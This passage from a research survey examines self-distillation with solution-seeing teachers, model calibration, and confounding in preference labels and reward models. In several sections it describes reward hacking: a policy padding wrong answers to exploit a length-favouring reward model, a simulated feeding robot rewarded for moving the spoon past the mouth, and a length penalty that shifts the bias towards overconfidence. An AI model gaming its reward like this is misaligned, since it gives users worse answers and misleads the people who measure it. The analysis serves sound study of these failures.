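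On-policy self-distillation separates the source of the text from the knowledge behind the feedback, because the student writes from the problem alone and only its teacher has seen the solution. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the teacher's prompt contains the solution and a request for a new one, but the teacher only judges the student's text and writes none itself. Hossain and colleagues relate this set-up to a problem that Swamy and colleagues studied, the imitation gap, which is the shortfall of a learner whose expert sees more than the learner does.

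*OGLS-SD* (2026) defines the ideal target as the teacher's average over the possible solutions. In theory, matching this average should give the student the right odds. In the example of the prize and the frog, half the teachers would choose box 1 and half box 2, so the student would correctly give each box a probability of one half.

But a teacher who has seen the prize has no reason to write "maybe", whichever box it is in. A student that matches the average of such teachers will therefore choose a box at random and name it without hedging.

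In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how seeing a solution changes what a model writes. They chose 100 mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved in an eighth to half of its attempts. They gave the model different amounts of help and counted how often it used ten markers of doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

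| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Tokens per response | Markers of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution without its long reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Much of the decline came from shorter responses, but markers of doubt also fell from 14 to fewer than 5 per 1,000 tokens.

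Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model separately on 800 correct responses of each kind. Responses written from the problem alone lowered its score on the AIME 2024 competition problems slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%. Responses written with the full solution in view lowered it to 20.2%. On the easier MATH500 problems, the score fell from 92.2% to 90.9% with the first set and to 65.5% with the second.

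This comes close to varying only the authors' knowledge. The same model wrote both sets, all the answers were correct, and neither set included negative examples. Distribution shift is still a possible explanation, though, because the responses written with the solution in view were about a sixth as long and much less like what the model normally writes.

Training on the student's own text did not prevent the damage. Kim and colleagues tested SDPO, a form of on-policy self-distillation developed by Hübotter and colleagues. When the teacher saw the full solution, the student's performance fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023, another competition set. The decline was smaller when the teacher saw the solution without its long reasoning. GRPO, which rewards correct answers without a teacher, raised the AIME score from 54.7% to 56.0%. These experiments varied how much the teacher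 knew while keeping the text on-policy. The offline runs used a different loss and different data, so we can't tell whether on-policy text reduced the harm.

Losing expressions of doubt seems harmful in itself. Kim and colleagues reran GRPO with a penalty on the ten markers, even in correct answers. Responses became shorter and scores fell, though less than with SDPO. A companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), fine-tuned five models on their own correct reasoning with expressions of doubt suppressed. All five got worse on AIME 2024. The strongest, with 32 billion parameters, went from solving 24 of the 30 problems to 13. The weakest solved only two fewer, which could easily be chance.

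A better-informed teacher can thus do damage without causing self-delusion in Ortega and colleagues' sense, in which the student mistakes its own words for evidence. The student may instead stop checking what it writes.

The damage does not occur everywhere. Hübotter and colleagues had found that SDPO outperformed GRPO in science, tool use and programming while shortening responses and reducing hedging. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the problems were. The 2,400 chemistry questions fell into six types, and the programming experiments used the same 131 problems for training and testing. The mathematics set had about 14,000 distinct problems, and the model was tested on new ones.

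To check this, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO learned quickly and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, its training score fell behind GRPO's. The confounding view can explain this, because a student trained repeatedly on similar problems can learn the information its teacher had, which is then no longer hidden. But narrow training also lets a student memorize, which would produce much the same pattern.

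### Whether students become overconfident

A student might also copy its teacher's confidence. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* that the problem alone does not determine how likely a teacher with extra information is to succeed. The student's best estimate of that likelihood, measured by squared error, is its own success rate. The student would be well calibrated if the extra information were neutral on average, but developers choose information that helps. If a student solves 40% of problems and its teacher solves 95% with the solution in view, the teacher's confidence is much too high for the student to copy.

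Zhang and colleagues asked models to state their confidence after each answer. On science questions, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average confidence rose from 89.7% to 97.2% after self-distillation from demonstrations. Its accuracy rose more, from 31.0% to 49.1%, so the gap between the two shrank from 58.7 to 48.1 points. Their figures therefore show that overconfidence decreased, although they write that it got worse. The gap shrank in all eight of their comparisons, which covered two models, two tasks and two methods of self-distillation, but it barely changed for Qwen on tool use.

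Overconfidence can arise without a teacher that has hidden information. GRPO has no such teacher, yet its calibration error was larger than SDPO's in three of four comparisons. The material shown to the informed teachers also included a confidence score close to 100%, so the teachers may just have been copying that score.

More worryingly, Qwen's confidence became less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones. On tool use, it gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one 39.6% of the time before training, counting ties as failures. After self-distillation from demonstrations, this fell to 8.5%, because Qwen now reported nearly complete confidence in almost everything. However, training an Olmo model on the same task raised this measure from 35.1% to 50.3%.

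Their remedy has the student attempt each problem several times, then replaces the stated confidence in both the response and the teacher's prompt with the student's success rate. A student that succeeds in three of eight attempts learns to report about 38% confidence. On tool use, this changed Qwen's confidence gap from 32.0 points to −0.7, and accuracy rose from 67.6% to 70.6%. On science questions it overcorrected, leaving the model underconfident by 11.8 points. As with Douglas and colleagues' padlock model, training on the model's own results improved calibration far more than skill.

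### What the solution adds

If the teacher's value came from hidden information, removing that information should weaken the student. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) tested this with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The students wrote responses to 3,200 mathematics problems, and their teachers saw either the problem and its solution or only the problem. The experiments also varied whether teacher and student used Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

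The largest lasting gains came when the teacher used thinking mode and the student did not. In this arrangement, students scored higher if their teacher had not seen the solution. Averaged over five sets of competition problems, the difference was 1.4 points for the smallest model, which could be chance, 15.2 points for the middle one and 8.6 points for the largest. When the students used thinking mode in the test, the differences were small and mixed. Qiu and Agarwal cite three other studies from 2026 in which self-distillation still helped after the solution was removed or replaced.

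The informed teachers did use the solution when solving problems themselves. On problems that the 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 12 earlier attempts, its success rate rose from 1% to 64% when it had the solution. But the teachers were poor at recognizing mistakes. Qiu and Agarwal gave them partial responses that contained an error and asked whether the work was correct so far. With the solution, teachers flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the errors. The two larger models flagged more errors without the solution than with it.

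Counterfactual teaching requires an expert whose advice accounts for the learner's mistakes. A teacher that overlooks a mistake can still reach the right answer by solving the problem from scratch, but its token probabilities may not show where the student went wrong. Qiu and Agarwal also trained students on verified corrections, and none of the versions became better at recovering from errors.

Qiu and Agarwal also measured how often a model persists in an early mistake. They cut off responses just after an error and had the same model, in thinking mode, continue them. When the three models weren't shown the solution, they failed to repair or abandon the error and reach a valid answer in 34% to 52% of attempts. Self-delusion would produce such failures, because the model would treat the flawed text as the work of a competent author. But showing the models the solution reduced the failure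 rate to between 11.5% and 25.5%, so many of the failures came from not knowing how to solve the problem. An unrelated solution made recovery less likely, so the improvement didn't come merely from having extra text.

Qiu and Agarwal's main comparison varied only the teacher's knowledge, and all the students learned from their own text. It shows that on-policy training can work well without hidden information, but not whether its advantage over offline training grows when the authors know more. Of these experiments, only Swamy and colleagues' slot-machine experiment varied both the influence of hidden knowledge and the type of learner. The advantage did grow there, in a task where the learner could eventually discover everything the expert knew.

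## Does fresh feedback remove confounding from preference labels?

The people who rate responses can introduce confounding too. A rater may be an expert or a beginner, generous or strict, and the dataset rarely records which. If such a trait also influences which responses the rater sees, it confounds the ratings, even when a language model with no private knowledge wrote every response.

Random assignment prevents confounding. A response counts as randomly assigned when the policy draws it using only information recorded in the dataset, such as the prompt, and the developer picks the judge without regard to the response. Responses to the same prompt then get similar judges on average, so a difference in verdicts that persists over many judgments must come from the responses themselves.

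On-policy sampling meets the first condition but not necessarily the second. Suppose a company sends its chatbot's longest answers to its most experienced raters, who are also the strictest. Long answers will get low scores because their raters are stricter, even if the current policy generated them.

### When users choose what they rate

Logs from public chatbots can break both conditions, because users write their own prompts and often choose which model or setting to use. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are generous raters and half are strict, and the log doesn't record which are which. Users can choose brief or detailed answers. Both groups prefer brief answers, but 80% of the generous users choose detailed answers and 80% of the strict users choose brief ones.

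| Approval rate | Brief answers | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Generous users | 90% | 80% |
| Strict users | 50% | 40% |
| Everyone in the log | 58% | 72% |
| Everyone, with random assignment | 70% | 60% |

Generous users give 80% of the logged ratings of detailed answers, so the logged approval rate is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40%, or 72%. If the developer tosses a coin to decide which kind of answer each user gets, each group gives half the ratings and the approval rate falls to 60%. A developer who trusted the log would choose the kind of answer that both groups like less.

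Preference pairs avoid this error because the same user judges both responses, so that user's generosity cancels out, but differences in taste between users do not. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users, get answers full of jargon and tend to like them. Suppose experts make up 20% of users and prefer the technical answer in a pair 90% of the time, while everyone else prefers it 30% of the time. Across all users, the technical answer would win 42% of comparisons. But if experts supply 70% of the logged pairs that contain a technical answer, it wins 72% of them.

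The experts' preference is right for their own questions, since they will read the answers. It is wrong when a reward model applies it to a beginner's question. On-policy sampling does not prevent this error, because it randomises the response but users still choose the prompts. To prevent it, the developer would have to show the same pairs to a random sample of users.

Sampling also doesn't ensure that people rate what they see. If 80% of users are satisfied, but 2% of satisfied users leave a rating while 10% of dissatisfied users do, only 44% of the ratings will be positive. According to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), the users who rate responses are mostly very pleased or very displeased, and a simple average of their ratings can differ from a system's true quality by 40 to 50 percentage points.

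### Random assignment without fresh samples

Ratings of old text can be free of confounding too. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, use datasets in which researchers randomly assigned existing texts to readers. Votes on social media can be confounded because no one assigns the texts at random. People who use hate speech, for example, are more likely than others both to read it and to rate it highly.

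Lin and colleagues want to know how a random member of the population would rate a language model's texts, on average. They estimate this from the old texts, which they reweight much as Ackermann and colleagues reweight old preference pairs:

value ≈ average of Y · P_model(X) / P_assign(X)

X is a text, Y is its rating, and P_assign is the probability that the researchers assigned that text. The method requires the researchers' texts to cover everything the model might write, and a few large weights can make the estimate very noisy.

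To reduce the noise, Lin and colleagues add a model g that predicts ratings and can learn from a larger, confounded dataset:

value ≈ average of (Y − g(X)) · P_model(X) / P_assign(X) + average of g over the model's texts

If g's predictions are 20 points too high for every text, the second average is 20 points too high and the first is about 20 points too low, so the errors cancel. Statisticians call this estimate doubly robust because it is right on average if either g or the assignment probabilities are correct. Without the first average, the formula closely matches what standard training against a reward model maximises, and nothing corrects g's errors.

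Lin and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B and texts about the Hong Kong protests. People had read a randomly assigned text and then rated how strongly the United States should support Hong Kong. The researchers reversed the sign of every rating used to train g, the model that scores texts. Training that relied on g alone then produced significantly worse texts, as judged by GPT-4, but doubly robust training did not. Both methods used g to score text generated by a language model, so scoring new text did not protect the method that relied on g alone from bad labels.

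Reversing every rating is an extreme way to imitate a confounder, though, since no hidden group of readers caused the error. Doubly robust training even did better with the reversed ratings, and Lin and colleagues don't explain why.

Other researchers have applied similar corrections to preference pairs. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose a method that is reliable, given enough data, if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses a small set of human labels to correct DPO training on a large set of biased AI labels.

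### How much variety the logs need

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out three assumptions under which we can infer from logged preferences what people would choose. Each label must be the one the person would give whenever they saw that pair. No unobserved factor may influence both which pair a person sees and which label they give. Every pair must also have some chance of appearing. This is unrealistic in practice for individual texts, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require it only for combinations of the features that matter.

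Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues to test what happens when the second and third assumptions weaken. In the original data, people who judged helpfulness saw requests for assistance, and people who judged harmlessness saw attempts to provoke harmful answers. Another team had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often a judge's goal matched the type of prompt. Their reward models received the judge's goal but not the prompt type.

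The simplest reward model correctly predicted 60.0% of the labels for mismatched prompts when goal and type were unrelated in training, and 54.9% when they always matched. But its accuracy on matching prompts rose from 60.9% to 64.1%, so a developer who tested it only on data like the training data would have seen an improvement.

When goal and prompt type matched in 90% of the training data, a version that discouraged the network from representing prompt type scored 58.9% on mismatched prompts, compared with 55.9% for the simplest model. When they matched in 100% of the data, its score fell to 53.5% because the training data had no mismatched examples.

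Another remedy is to record the hidden variable. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) describes writing the judge's preferences, such as a liking for concise answers, into the instructions at the start of the prompt. After DPO, a model trained this way was less biased towards particular features and length. It scored slightly lower on one chat benchmark and higher on another.

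### The author as a confounder

Some developers skip the judge and take pairs from a large and a small model, always labelling the large model's response as better. The author then determines both the style of a response and its label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single feature of style predicts the label:

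accuracy = 1/2 + |p_large − p_small| / 2

Here p is the share of each model's responses that have the feature. If the large model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the small one in 30%, someone who looks only for bullet points can pick the "better" response 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models will not change this.

Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with DPO. Training on preference pairs from many models, ranked by a language-model judge, raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Training on pairs from just two models lowered the score by an average of 0.1 points across several choices of the two models. In further experiments without a judge, adding more generating models recovered part of the difference for most of the models they trained.

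On-policy pairs remove this confounder, because one policy writes both responses. Someone still has to judge which response is better.

### Features that come in one text

Random assignment can show that judges prefer one whole text to another, but not which feature they prefer it for. Suppose a judge approves every correct answer and no others. If 80% of a policy's long answers and 40% of its short answers are correct, long answers will win more often. A reward model that detects length more easily than correctness may then reward length, even though the developer assigned every response at random.

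The policy can exploit this by padding its wrong answers. New labels from the same judge would expose the mistake, because the judge would reject the padded answers. But a judge who likes long answers for their own sake would approve of the padding, so fresh feedback would measure that judge's taste accurately and the trained model would still be too wordy.

Useful features can also be hard to tell apart when they are correlated. In the public dataset UltraFeedback, the scores for truthfulness and for following instructions have a correlation of 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar labelled pairs from this dataset with a formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight, then trained reward models on subsets of them. When the two scores had a correlation of 0.6 in training, accuracy was 67.8% on pairs like those in training but 59.7% on pairs where one response was more truthful and the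 other followed instructions better. When the scores were uncorrelated in training, the figures were 69.3% and 64.5%.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show how badly a reward model can fail in this way. They used simulated robot tasks with a known true reward, which they used to label 52,326 pairs of attempts at each task. In a task where a robot had to feed a person, most attempts approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. It ranked 97.6% of new pairs correctly, but it also rewarded the robot for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The robot trained on this reward model succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% when trained on the true reward. In an itch-scratching task, the reward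 model was 92.8% accurate, but the robot succeeded only 1.3% of the time.

A judge may also base a preference on information the reward model doesn't receive. When Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the reward model's input, the feeding robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

Fresh labels did not fix the policy in a preliminary experiment by Tien and colleagues, although one would expect them to correct such errors, since the new attempts would include spoons behind heads. In each of 50 rounds, the team labelled ten attempts by the latest policy, comparing them with one another and with the old attempts, and then retrained the reward model and the policy. The reward model still made very few errors on test pairs, and the policy still performed poorly, even though the judge was perfect and the attempts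 were on-policy. Ten attempts per round may have been too few to outweigh the original data.

Language models show a similar pattern with length. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports that reward models tend to give longer responses higher scores and that PPO makes responses much longer, even with fresh samples.

Penalizing length, the obvious remedy, can shift the problem to another trait of the responses. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalized length while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on its own samples. Its responses became shorter but also more confident, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without the penalty, neither its confidence nor its accuracy changed.

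On-policy samples still help detect such failures. Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of responses cannot distinguish a correction that works from one that shifts the bias to another feature, even if the tester knows the true rewards. A tester can tell the two apart by tracking several features at once in the trained policy's own responses. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had worked.

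### Changing one feature at a time

Learning the effect of a single feature requires changing only that feature of the text. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) uses a language model to do this. The language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. The reward model trains on the original and the rewrite as a preference pair.

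A more complete answer is usually longer, so training on these pairs alone could still make the reward model favour length. Srivastava and colleagues therefore also match pairs of answers with an unrelated question and label them as ties. For example, two answers about tides would be a tie for a question about tax, even if one is longer, because neither answers the question.

On RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank responses, this raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter model from 81.2% to 87.8%. An earlier method that also added training pairs reached 82.5%. Most of the gain was in safety and reasoning. In a version that scored each response separately, the new method did 3.3 points worse than the earlier one on difficult chat comparisons.

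Srivastava and colleagues also used their reward model to choose the best of 32 responses. With GPT-4 as the judge, its choice beat an ordinary reward model's choice 45% of the time, lost 22% of the time, and tied otherwise. They did not run the harder test of training a policy against the reward model with reinforcement learning. The method also relies on a language model to decide which qualities matter, so it can miss qualities that the language model misses.

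Rewriting can change more than the intended feature, for instance by tidying the grammar. *RATE* (2024) describes a way to measure a feature's effect on a reward model despite these side effects. A language model rewrites each text to change the feature, then rewrites the result to change the feature back. Comparing the two rewrites cancels the side effects they share.

Another approach is to separate relevant from irrelevant features inside the reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that scores from such a model barely varied with response length on mathematics problems. But the test used existing responses, so by Lamparth and colleagues' argument it can't rule out that a policy would exploit some other feature.

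### Interventional feedback

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning as Debiasing*, use "interventional feedback" to mean something else. They treat the pretraining data and the prompt as confounders, and fine-tuning as an intervention on the model. For each prompt, they take the absolute difference between the rewards for the current policy's response and the starting model's response, rescale it, and use it to weight that example in PPO. If the starting model's response earns 0.2 and the current policy's earns 0.9, the difference is 0.7. If both earn 0.5, the example has no weight.

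In one test, the average toxicity of GPT-2's text was 0.117 before training, 0.083 after ordinary PPO and 0.049 after weighted PPO. Weighted PPO also had lower toxicity scores than ordinary PPO on two detectors not used in training, 0.145 against 0.175 on one and 0.057 against 0.078 on the other. It also did better at writing positive film reviews and unbiased news summaries.

These gains are not evidence that the method removed confounding. The weight compares two whole texts, so it cannot isolate the effect of any one feature. Ordinary PPO also already learned from the policy's own samples. Concentrating on prompts where the reward has changed most might help for reasons other than reduced confounding. Xia and colleagues also acknowledge that the reward model should be free of biases from its training data, and that theirs may not be.

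### What each kind of judge can correct

A fixed reward model carries any confounding in its training labels into online training, even though the policy's new responses are randomly assigned. Cleaner labels therefore cannot explain why online training outperforms offline training when both depend on the same labels, as in Tang and colleagues' main comparison.

Fresh labels can remove confounding by users' traits if the developer also controls which people judge which responses. Automated checkers remove more confounding because their verdicts don't depend on anyone's taste, but they do so only for the properties they test. For example, a program that compares final answers will approve a correct answer reached by bad reasoning.

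| Source of error | Fixed reward model | Fresh labels from people or an AI model | Program or real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' traits influenced which responses they rated | No correction | Corrects it if the developer assigns responses and judges at random | Corrects it |
| The author's style gave away the label | No correction | Corrects it if one policy writes both responses | Corrects it |
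| The authors knew facts that the model lacks | No correction if the old labels reflect those facts | Corrects it if the judges can check the facts | Corrects it for the outcomes it records |
| The reward model credits the wrong feature | No correction, and training exploits the error | May correct it once new responses separate the features | Avoids it for whatever it tests |
| The judge likes the wrong feature | No correction | No correction from the same kind of judge | Avoids it for whatever it tests |
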